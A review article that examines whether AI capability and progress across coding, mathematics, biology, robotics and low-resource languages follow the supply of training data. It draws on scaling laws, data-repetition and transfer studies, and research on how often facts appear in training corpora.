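# Has AI progress followed the supply of training data? Evidence from coding, mathematics, biology, robotics and languages

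## What the data-availability claim says and how it can be tested

Modern AI systems get their abilities from data, and some fields have far more of it than others. Programmers have put enormous quantities of code on public websites, while recordings of a robot arm folding a towel exist only where somebody set out to make them. Many forecasters infer that AI will improve first and most where training data is plentiful. The data-availability model generalizes this to the claim that differences in AI capability or progress between domains follow differences in the supply of training data.

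If the claim holds, a forecaster can guess which work AI will take on next by looking at where data are plentiful. The years from 2023 to 2025 make a good test because AI advanced quickly but unevenly, and the domains started with very different amounts of data. Public data were vast for coding and much scarcer for mathematics, though computers can check many mathematical answers. Biology had large databases on some subjects and almost nothing on others. Robotics had very little data, and thousands of languages had hardly any text online.

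Several writers hold versions of this view. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, expects AI to automate tasks earlier when it can train on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime, especially where evolution has done little to perfect the human skill. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes to better data much of the progress that forecasters credit to better algorithms. The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, blames the long wait for general-purpose robots on a shortage of recordings of robots at work. One doubter is Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who argues in Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec’s paradox* that nobody has a tested principle for predicting which tasks will be easy for AI.

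### How developers train a model

Most large language models are trained in the same stages, in roughly the same order. The figures in *Olmo 3*, by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published the data and code for every stage of its Olmo 3 models.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Olmo 3's developers pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from text that people had written for other purposes, such as web pages and academic papers. They then trained it on about 100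 billion tokens chosen to improve its mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and then on another 50 to 100 billion to help it handle long documents.

The product is a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete. A user who types in a question may get back a list of further questions. To deal with this, developers fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good responses, and its output comes to follow the same pattern.

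In reinforcement learning (RL), usually the last stage of training, the model makes its own attempts and is adjusted towards those that score well. One way to score them is to have people rank thousands of responses and train a separate network to predict the rankings. That network then grades the model's output. Where a task has a checkable answer, a program called a verifier can do the grading instead, for example by running code against a set of tests or comparing a final number with the known solution. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, describes grading by a learned judge as a way to teach taste, and grading by a program as a way to teach judgment.

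A verifier reduces the amount of data a domain needs, because the model can learn from its own attempts without anyone writing new examples, but it does not remove the need. RL strengthens what a model already sometimes gets right, so if every attempt at a task fails, all the scores are equal and there is nothing to strengthen. This "cold-start problem" is common enough in practice that Verma gives it a chapter. Pretraining data may therefore still determine where RL can begin, even in a domain with a perfect verifier. Pretraining and its two extensions also took about 47 of the roughly 56 days that the larger Olmo 3 model needed.

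Natural data are data that people or nature produced for reasons other than training AI, such as a Wikipedia article or a protein structure measured in a laboratory. Synthetic data come from a model, a program or a simulator. Examples include a million addition problems with answers generated by a short script, and reasoning that a language model writes out for another model to imitate. Ettinger and colleagues used the latter kind in fine-tuning. In self-play, a model generates its own opponents or problems and learns from the results. For example, two copies of a chess program play each other, and the rules of chess determine who won. Transfer is improvement in one domain that comes from training on another, as when training on Python makes a model better at a programming language that is rare in its training data.

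Researchers disagree about how far AI systems can transfer what they learn in one domain to others. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Ajeya Cotra, debating him, asks what would happen if models got better at transferring what they learn in domains where data are easy to collect.

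### Three versions of the claim

People who say that AI progress follows the supply of data can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The level claim is that, at a given time, capability is higher in domains with more data. Raw scores cannot settle this, because if a model gets 90 per cent on a Python exam and 50 per cent on a biology exam, the biology exam may just be harder. A useful test keeps the task the same and varies the supply of data, for instance by setting the same programming exercise in Python and in a language with few public examples. A higher score in Python would support the claim, provided the rarer language is not harder in itself, while equal scores would count against it.

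The pace claim is that domains with more data improve faster. It would be doubtful if a data-poor domain kept up with the data-rich ones over the same period, or if progress in some domain sped up sharply while its stock of natural data stayed the same. A domain can have the higher level without improving faster, and which domain improves faster can depend on the measure. Suppose a model's score on an exam rises from 90 to 95 per cent in English and from 40 to 70 per cent in Yoruba. English scores higher throughout, but Yoruba gains six times as many percentage points. Measured by error rate, the two improve at the same pace, because the model halves its errors in both.

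The precondition claim is the boldest, holding that a domain cannot advance until its data exist. Alexander Wissner-Gross made an early form of this claim in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016). He dated the algorithm and the dataset behind each of six well-known advances, from speech recognition in 1994 to Atari games in 2015. On average, the advance came about 18 years after the algorithm and less than three years after the dataset. Jack Morris makes a similar case for recent systems in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He ties each of four breakthroughs to a new source of data: labelled images, the text of the web, human judgments of text quality, and verifiers.

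One clear case of an advance without the data would refute the universal form of the precondition claim. A dataset that went unused for a decade would not refute it, because data can be necessary without being sufficient. The short delays that Wissner-Gross found are suggestive, but they have other possible explanations. Researchers may assemble a dataset because a problem has started to look solvable. In his translation example, Google gathered the text in the same year as the breakthrough, so the collecting looks like part of the project. Computers also became faster over the same years.

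These lists also define data too broadly. Wissner-Gross's Atari "dataset" is a collection of games for a program to play, with no recorded examples of good play. Morris's verifiers are programs that check a model's output. If games and checkers count as data, almost any success in machine learning has data behind it, and the claim can hardly be proved wrong. Restricting the claim to natural data makes it easier to test. It also makes the claim more useful for forecasting, because companies can commission other kinds of data wherever they want progress. Millidge points to the billions of dollars spent on expert-written questions and on imitation websites for models to practise in. In such cases, plentiful data may be a sign that a laboratory has already decided to improve a skill.

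### Why the supply of data is hard to measure

Text is measured in tokens, structural biology data in protein structures and robotics data in hours of operation, and there is no fixed rate for converting one into another. Goldberg converts text into the years a person would need to read it, and estimates on that basis that language has around 100,000 times as much data as robotics. But an hour of reading may not be as useful to a language model as an hour of towel-folding is to a robot, and a protein structure has no duration at all. Erdil's comparison with human experience avoids part of this problem by dividing the data available to an AI system by the data a person receives in the same domain, so that the units cancel. This works tolerably well for language but not for protein structures, which nobody learns to predict through everyday experience. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate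 a model's error to its size, data and computation, mostly avoid the problem by counting one kind of data at a time.

Testing the claim also requires deciding which data belong to a domain. By Goldberg's figures, YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. Many of the clips show people handling objects, but they don't include the motor commands that a robot has to learn. Counting YouTube makes robotics look well supplied, but the rest of the supply is tiny. The largest dataset that Goldberg knew of from people steering robots by remote control held about one year of data, and the package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, had produced 22 years.

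Even within a single kind of data, quantity can be a poor guide to performance. Olmo 3.1 Think trained on roughly a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size. Ettinger and colleagues found that Olmo almost equalled Qwen 3 on the competition mathematics problems of AIME 2024, scoring 80.6 per cent against 80.8, but trailed it by 83.3 to 90.2 on the coding test LiveCodeBench. The two models differ in much besides their data, so the comparison shows only that token count is a weak predictor of performance.

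Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a more controlled test. The experimenters trained small models using different combinations of public text collections and published model designs from 2019 to 2025. They then measured how much computation each combination needed to reach a given score on fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computation by a factor of 12, and moving from the 2019 design to the 2025 design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Most of the collections are different selections from the same web crawl, so a large part of the gain comes from better selection. The experimenters suspect that filtering matters less for big models because they have room for mediocre text as well as good.

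One result in that experiment suggests that how useful a dataset is depends on the test, which makes it hard to rank domains by volume. The Pile, a collection from 22 sources that include computer code, patents and medical papers, did worse than the smaller and narrower collection that preceded it, probably because code and patents help little with multiple-choice questions in English. The figure for the Pile is partly extrapolated, and the experimenters expect its size to be an advantage in larger models.

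Differences in variety also make the supply of training data hard to measure. Thousands of industrial robots work around the clock, but Goldberg notes that companies save little of what they record, partly because most of the robots repeat the same weld or dab of paint. Ten thousand hours of recordings of one weld may be little more useful for training than the first hundred.

The historical record does not separate data from other causes either. Forecasters often use "algorithmic progress" to mean any fall in the computation needed for a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that this includes gains from better data as well as from better algorithms.

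### What developers disclose

Even a researcher who solved all these problems would need figures that most companies don't publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 AI companies on a 100-point scale for openness about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the criteria and the set of companies also changed. Training data was among the subjects companies revealed least about.

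*What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) is a more detailed audit that covers only pretraining. It checks 41 entries, each a model release or group of releases, from 17 families against 24 of the index's criteria. It includes only models with downloadable parameters, which leaves out the closed systems of the leading American laboratories. The average entry met 8.9 of the 24 criteria. Developers disclosed the total size of their data for 37 of the 41 entries, but they gave the breakdowns most needed to test the data-availability model far less often, with an adequate breakdown by domain for only three entries and by language for only two.

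Disclosure does not reliably improve with time. Meta listed the data sources for its first Llama model and the share each contributed, but its later reports contain no equivalent. In Islam and Zaman's audit, the scores of successive DeepSeek models fell from 6 to 3. The marking was strict, so even a partial description could score zero. The audit also left out fine-tuning and RL, so it cannot show how much synthetic data or practice with verifiers went into the finished products.

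No entry met the criterion for overlap between training data and test questions. That gap makes capability harder to measure, because a model trained on the test questions may score well from memory. Researchers outside the companies mostly work around both gaps. Some estimate the supply of data from public sources, such as the number of pages in a web crawl or files in a code archive. Others train smaller models on data they control.

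## What scaling theory predicts about data and capability

Scaling laws turn the idea that more data helps into an estimate of how much. Many of those now in use descend from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one formula to the results:

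L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the extra loss from a model's limited size, and B/D^b, the data term, is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, a and b from the training runs.

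The exponent b determines how quickly the data term shrinks as data increases. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 0.2849, so ten times as much data would cut the data term by 48 per cent (10^−0.2849 ≈ 0.52). Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed most of the data from a published plot and found that the formula fitted it badly. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The refitted exponent is 0.3658, which makes the cut 57 per cent.

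With the refitted constants, a model with a billion parameters has a loss of about 2.63 after training on 10 billion tokens and 2.37 after 100 billion. This means the probability it typically gives the correct next token rises from about 7 per cent to 9 per cent. The next tenfold increase, to a trillion tokens, lowers the loss by only another 0.11.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training Chinchilla with about the same computation as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. By the refitted formula, the smaller size should raise the loss by about 0.03 and the extra data should lower it by about 0.06. Chinchilla did perform better, beating Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

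Later researchers have questioned the formula's shape as well as its constants. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports almost the same data exponent from the same runs, 0.3672, but finds that the formula fits relatively poorly. Fitting each model size separately gives exponents from roughly 0.3 to 0.6, so a tenfold increase in data could cut the data term by 50 to 75 per cent. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a revised law that, on one large set of training runs, more than halves the error in extrapolating to bigger datasets. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the exponents are fixed, at about a third for data, and that only the coefficients vary. If that also held across domains, ten times the data would cut the data term by about 54 per cent in every domain.

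Code offers a partial check on the theory. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on public code and got a data exponent of 0.2983, which implies that ten times as much data cuts the data-dependent part of the loss by about 50 per cent. They also found that a model of a given size needs more data for code than for ordinary text. At a large fixed amount of computation, the best of the three ratios they tried was 150 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20 or so for text. They think this is because code is so repetitive that a model needs a lot of it to encounter anything new. Using the ratio for text raised the loss by only about 1 per cent. Still, the result suggests that forecasters should compare a domain's supply of data with its needs, which makes coding's advantage smaller than it appears from raw token counts.

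### Why a large stock does not mean fast progress

The formula partly supports the level claim, because if two domains have the same constants, the one with more data has the lower loss. But real domains have different constants, so their losses cannot be compared directly. Luo and colleagues found lower losses in code than in ordinary text, probably because strict syntax and standard templates make code easier to predict.

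The pace claim does not follow from the formula. If D stays the same, so does the data term, B/D^b, however large D is. Over a short period, new data reduces the loss by b times the data term times the percentage growth in the data. A large stock that isn't growing therefore adds nothing to the rate of improvement. When a large stock does grow, the same percentage growth lowers the loss by less, because the data term is already small. If two domains share the refitted constants, and one has 10 billion tokens and the other a trillion, doubling the data lowers the loss by about 0.10 in the first and 0.02 in the second.

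*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by 3 per cent a year, while the computation developers use for pretraining grows fourfold each year. Expanding a training set by 3 per cent a year would lower the data term by about 1 per cent a year, far too little to explain rapid progress. Developers were able to expand their training sets much faster only because they had not yet used most of the existing text.

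A domain with a fixed stock of data can still improve if developers use more computation to train larger models, which shrinks A/N^a. But the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^b, which is about 2.28 for 10 billion tokens. A model with only a billion parameters would do slightly better than this after a trillion tokens, if the formula holds at that scale. To get past this limit without new data, developers must either get more out of the data they have or draw on other domains.

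### Training on the same data again

The simplest way to get more out of a dataset is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, some of which went through the same text hundreds of times. They replaced D in the loss formula with an effective amount of data, D′:

D′ = U + U × H × (1 − e^(−R/H))

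U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. H determines how quickly repeated text loses its value, and was estimated from the experiments to be about 15.

If a model trains on 10 billion unique tokens four times, R is 3. Since e^(−3/15) is about 0.819, D′ is 10 + 10 × 15 × 0.181, or about 37 billion. The model processes 40 billion tokens and learns about as much as it would from 37 billion fresh ones. With further repetition, D′ approaches a limit of 160 billion, which more computation cannot raise. With the refitted exponent, four passes cut the data term by 38 per cent compared with one pass, and unlimited passes would cut it by 64 per cent.

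Muennighoff and colleagues' largest comparison is consistent with the claim that repeating data a few times does little harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than that of one trained on 178 billion different tokens. But the formula cannot predict that repetition will make a model worse, as happened to some of their models after too many passes.

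Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the harm from repetition directly by comparing each repeated run with runs of the same model on fresh data. On a second pass, each repeated token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The value of further passes depended heavily on the size of the model relative to the data. When models saw a billion unique tokens four times, the average repeated token was worth 0.81 of a fresh one to a model with 59 million parameters and 0.59 to a model with a billion parameters. The 2023 formula gives 0.91 for both. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same data. A fixed pool of data therefore limits the useful size of a model as well as the number of passes. For 500 million tokens, their fit predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and about five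 passes.

Better training methods can push these limits back. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models on only 100 million tokens. An earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at a modest computation budget, and its scaling law predicted that more computation would raise the loss. Baron and colleagues adjusted the training settings for each model size and number of passes over the data, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models (ensembling). Their loss kept falling as computation grew, and dropped below 3.20 at ten times that budget.

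Kim and colleagues had already combined ensembling with much stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and so discourages memorization. On 200 million tokens of web text, they estimated that standard methods would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best recipe, even with unlimited computation. They also tried repetition and ensembling in continued pretraining, in which developers train a model on one domain after it has trained on general text. With 4 billion tokens of mathematics, their models outperformed one trained in the default way on all 73 billion tokens of the same collection. This would be a large gain for a domain with no new natural data. But most of these experiments used tiny datasets by commercial standards, and ensembles take a lot of computation to train.

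### Borrowing data from another domain

Scaling theory's own explanation of how a data-poor domain can do well is transfer. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models only on Python and others on English text first and Python afterwards. For each model that began with English, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to reach the same loss. They named this quantity the effective data transferred. Where Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

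T = k × F^α × N^β

T is the effective data transferred and F is the amount of Python the model actually trained on, both in characters. N is again the number of parameters. For transfer from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with a billion parameters and 10 million characters of Python, T is about 910 million characters, so pretraining on English is equivalent to 91 times the Python in the dataset. With 100 million characters of Python, T rises only to about 1.4 billion, or 14 times the dataset, so pretraining adds proportionally more when the dataset is small.

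These constants give only order-of-magnitude estimates. For a model the size of GPT-3 with a single character of Python, they give about 360 million characters, close to the 370 million that Hernandez and colleagues report. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters, they give a multiple of about 475, but the measured curves show roughly 1,000. The formula also applies only when F is at most a tenth of the data that would bring the model within about 1 per cent of its best possible performance. Beyond that point, pretraining on English made small models perform worse.

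Transfer changes the argument about pace, because T grows with N even when F is fixed. Making the model ten times larger multiplies T by 2.4 with no additional Python data. In the experiments, models trained only on a small Python dataset soon stopped improving as they got larger, while pretrained models kept improving. A domain with little data may therefore advance for as long as general-purpose models keep growing. Some of the data behind that progress would come from other domains and would not appear in a count of the domain's own data.

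How much transfers depends on how similar the domains are. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced half of the English with programming languages other than Python, the constants changed, which raises T in the example from 0.9 billion to 2.6 billion characters. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used a formula that includes a "transfer gap", the part of the error that data from the target domain can remove but even unlimited pretraining cannot. When the gap is large, there is little substitute for collecting data from the target domain. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in heart recordings. Pretraining reduced the data needed for all six medical tasks, but it helped most with tasks close to the original training and transferred poorly to detecting structural heart disease.

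Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, built this into a law in which general text counts towards a domain's data, but for less than text from the domain itself. They sorted a web crawl into 16 topics, trained one model on everything for a while, then trained 16 copies of it on one topic each. At large budgets, a model that never specialized needed up to 50 times as much data to reach the same loss. This suggests that a model gains a good deal from data on a specific topic, even when the topic is within ordinary web text.

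Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, trained small models on web text for different lengths of time and then continued the pretraining on code or mathematics. Models trained longer on web text started out better in the new domain but gained less from each further increase in code or mathematics data. The scaling exponent for the new data fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of web-text tokens. A mathematics dataset may therefore improve a heavily trained model less than a lightly trained one.

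Adding general text can also hurt performance. Luo and colleagues added English to their code data while keeping the amount of code the same. Their fitted curves show a benefit for small models with little code, but those models are smaller than any they trained. At 0.94 billion parameters, code alone gave the lower loss at every ratio of data to parameters. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) found that models with up to a billion parameters were worse at English if the first half of their training was on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. Those models also saw less English overall, which may explain part of the gap. The experiment did not test the more usual order, with code or mathematics last.

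### How much public text is left

The best-known estimate of the remaining supply, now two and a half years old, comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024). They put the stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and possible repetition. Epoch AI, which published the study, gives a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues expected language models to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued, or earlier if developers trained models on unusually large amounts of data for their size. At least one earlier forecast has slipped. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) quoted a prediction that high-quality English text would run out by 2024.

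The 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main pretraining stage are about 2 per cent of the central estimate. The estimate combines all kinds of text, so it does not show how close any one domain is to running out. It also leaves out protein structures and recordings of robots.

### What the theory predicts for the five domains

All of these formulas predict loss, and the step from loss to capability is less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results and found that performance on tasks closely followed a linear scaling trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Nor do the formulas cover reinforcement learning. The theory is therefore a better guide to the direction of differences between domains than to their size:

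- Coding should reach a high level, and models should do better in common programming languages than in rare ones. Once developers have used most of the public code, fast progress has to come from something other than more of it.
- Mathematics should benefit from transfer as general models grow. A sudden acceleration without new mathematical text would need an explanation from outside these formulas, such as training with verifiers, unless developers had found much better ways to use the text they had.
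- In biology, models should do well on proteins and cells that resemble the contents of large databases and worse on unfamiliar ones, because text probably offers little to fill the gaps.
- Robotics should have the lowest level, but each tenfold increase in relevant recordings should bring a sizeable gain. Video and text can help only to the extent that they transfer to motor control.
- Models should perform worse in languages with little text, but the gap should narrow as they grow, especially for languages similar to well-supplied ones.

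## Studies that count how often a topic appears in training data

If the level claim is right, it should hold within a single model as well as between domains, so the model should do better on the facts, numbers and objects that came up most often in its training data. Where a developer has published the training corpus, researchers can check this by comparing how often each item occurs with the model's accuracy on it.

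An early study of this kind, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, looked at arithmetic. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each whole number appears in the Pile, the training corpus of the open model GPT-J. They then had GPT-J multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. Given two worked examples, it got 36 per cent of the products right, but it was 78 percentage points more accurate when the first number was in the most common tenth than when it was in the least common tenth. On addition problems, it got 88 per cent right and the gap was 17 points. The gap almost disappeared when the task was to convert decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end. GPT-J had plenty of examples of even the less common numbers, which occur in the Pile millions of times.

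In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to individual trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough. In a sample of 300 documents that the researchers read, 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question they were matched to, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant.

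The largest of these studies, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), examined 10 models that match images with text and 24 that generate images from text. It collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tests, such as types of object and names of activities, and counted the training images that showed each one. An image counted only if its caption contained the word and an image-tagging program also found the concept in the picture. Across models, tasks and training sets, performance on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its image count.

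### Ten times the data for each equal gain

A log-linear relationship has the form

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of training examples of a concept and b is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase. Suppose b is 10, and a model recognizes 30 per cent of pictures of a bird that appears in 100 training images. It would recognize 40 per cent if there were 1,000 images, 50 per cent if there were 10,000 and 60 per cent if there were 100,000. The first ten-point gain takes 900 extra images and the third takes 90,000. BLOOM's results on trivia have about this slope, since a thousandfold increase in documents went with a gain of just over 30 points. The line has to flatten eventually, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent.

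Like the scaling laws, this result supports the level claim but not the pace claim. Doubling the number of images adds b × log₁₀(2), or about 3 points in the example, whether it goes from 100 to 200 or from 100,000 to 200,000.

Udandarao and colleagues tested two other explanations for the straight line. Common concepts are more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, so similarity might explain the higher accuracy, rather than frequency. They took a dataset of 200 million images, removed the 50 million most similar to the tests, and tested a model trained on the rest. It performed much worse overall, but its accuracy on a concept still rose with the logarithm of the concept's frequency. The pattern also held for models trained on 30 million synthetic images and captions with a mix of concepts deliberately unlike the web's.

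They then built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts across the training sets, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty image-and-text models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. Among the higher-capacity models, the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose, with each extra point on ImageNet matched by about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

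### Whether newer models still struggle with rare inputs

Kandpal and colleagues' estimate that a model would need at least a quadrillion parameters to do well on facts with fewer than 100 relevant documents, extrapolated from BLOOM models of different sizes, now looks too pessimistic. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages, using page views as a stand-in for frequency. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the popular facts and 94.5 per cent of the rare ones. The gap was much wider when the model had to produce a stored fact without first writing out any reasoning. Large models therefore now have more trouble retrieving rare facts than storing them, though small models still fail to store many of them.

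*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports similar results for questions about obscure facts that have several correct answers. The three strongest models gave at least one correct answer more than 97 per cent of the time, but a complete answer only about half the time. Open models with under 10 billion parameters gave complete answers about 5 per cent of the time. Turning on reasoning raised this rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 14 percentage points, so more computation when answering can partly make up for scarce data.

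Puzzles with a fixed procedure are a harder test for the data-availability model, because the procedure works equally well on common and rare inputs. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would nevertheless do worse when the right answer was improbable text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested whether this still held for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with RL to reason before answering. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The model decoded 92 per cent of the messages with the most probable solutions and 47 per cent of those with the least probable.

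They also compared common versions of a task with rare ones, such as sorting words in alphabetical order and in reverse. Earlier models had done far worse on some of the rare versions, but o1-preview did about equally well on both. A gap reappeared when the researchers made the sorting harder by using only words that began with "i". The model also used far more tokens to decode text shifted by 12 places than by the more common 13, even where its accuracy was the same. Training in reasoning had therefore weakened the effect of frequency but had not removed it. However, o1-preview is two years old, and newer models may need harder puzzles to show any gap.

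*Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that automatically written instructions also improved the decoding of shift ciphers. They helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet.

Frequency matters much less for grammar. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, tested whether open models assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs that differed in one grammatical point. Replacing common words with words around 160 times rarer lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. Accuracy fell most where the grammar depended on a particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object. It hardly fell for agreement between words, as in "this book" and "these books". The word frequencies came from a general list, not from the models' own training data.

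*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) deals with whole domains, which is closer to the question of which fields will advance first. It tests models that forecast a series of numbers, such as hourly temperatures. All the test data dated from 2026, after every pretrained model was released, so none of the models could have memorized them. The best pretrained model had an error 28 per cent lower than the best classical statistical method on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages. A classical method did best on electricity data, and no method was detectably better than any other on exchange rates.

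Visits to Wikipedia pages also make up most of the training data of TimesFM, one of the pretrained families. Because these series might simply suit all pretrained models, Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared TimesFM with a rival family, Chronos, on identical series. TimesFM's average rank among the six pretrained models was better than Chronos's by 0.53 places on Wikipedia and by 0.09 elsewhere. The rank-biserial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 with 0 meaning no difference, was −0.13. This means that TimesFM's advantage would be larger on a randomly chosen Wikipedia series than on one from another domain about 56 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The effect is modest and comes from one domain and one pair of families, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi call it an association.

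### Frequency, difficulty and human interest

Common things differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency. Small and round numbers are both common and easy to multiply, which may partly explain why GPT-J's arithmetic is more accurate with common numbers. Some of the rare concepts in "Let It Wag!" are species that most people could not distinguish from related species. People also write more about what interests them, and may describe it more clearly and cover more aspects of it.

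Kandpal and colleagues did the most to separate these causes. They found that people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest training documents, so those questions were not inherently harder, although finding an answer on a page is easier than remembering it. Fame alone did not explain the results either, because among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about the subject no longer predicted the models' accuracy.

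They also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then trained another after deleting every relevant document for a sample of trivia questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It did only slightly worse on questions that had few, because the first model had already done badly on those. Some of the correlation is therefore causal, at least for facts.

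*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment. Researchers inserted artificial tasks into a pretraining corpus at frequencies they chose, then trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The larger models learned tasks that were too rare for the smaller ones, which fits the scaling-law prediction that bigger models can improve without new data.

Most of these studies compare items within one domain, so they provide little evidence about whether AI will master biology before robotics. The studies also don't follow domains over time, so they cannot test the claim about the pace of progress. Matched tests, such as those in common and rare programming languages or the respelled language puzzles of LINGOLY-TOO, control better for differences in difficulty.

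### Recalling facts and applying procedures

Frequency in training data should matter more for recall than for reasoning, because a model cannot work out Dante's birthplace from general principles but can multiply two numbers it has never seen together if it has learned how to multiply. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They measured the correlation between the probability a model gave to the correct answer and how often matching phrases from the question and answer occurred together in the Pile. The correlation was strongest for trivia, at over 0.35, and was not statistically significant for translation or school mathematics problems.

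The mathematics result is weak evidence because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of the problems. Translations improved as the number of matching phrases in the corpus rose, so data still mattered for translation, even though the models were not reproducing the corpus's statistics.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the documents that influenced particular answers. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million pretraining documents. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a document changed the probability of a given answer, because retraining a model without each document in turn would have taken far too much compute. They ranked all 5 million documents by this estimate for each of 40 factual and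 40 mathematical questions per model.

The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7 per cent and zero. The documents that influenced answers to mathematical questions tended to show a method. For questions about the slope of a line through two points, the top 100 documents for the larger model always included code or a formula for calculating slopes. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, whatever the numbers, while the influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to the next.

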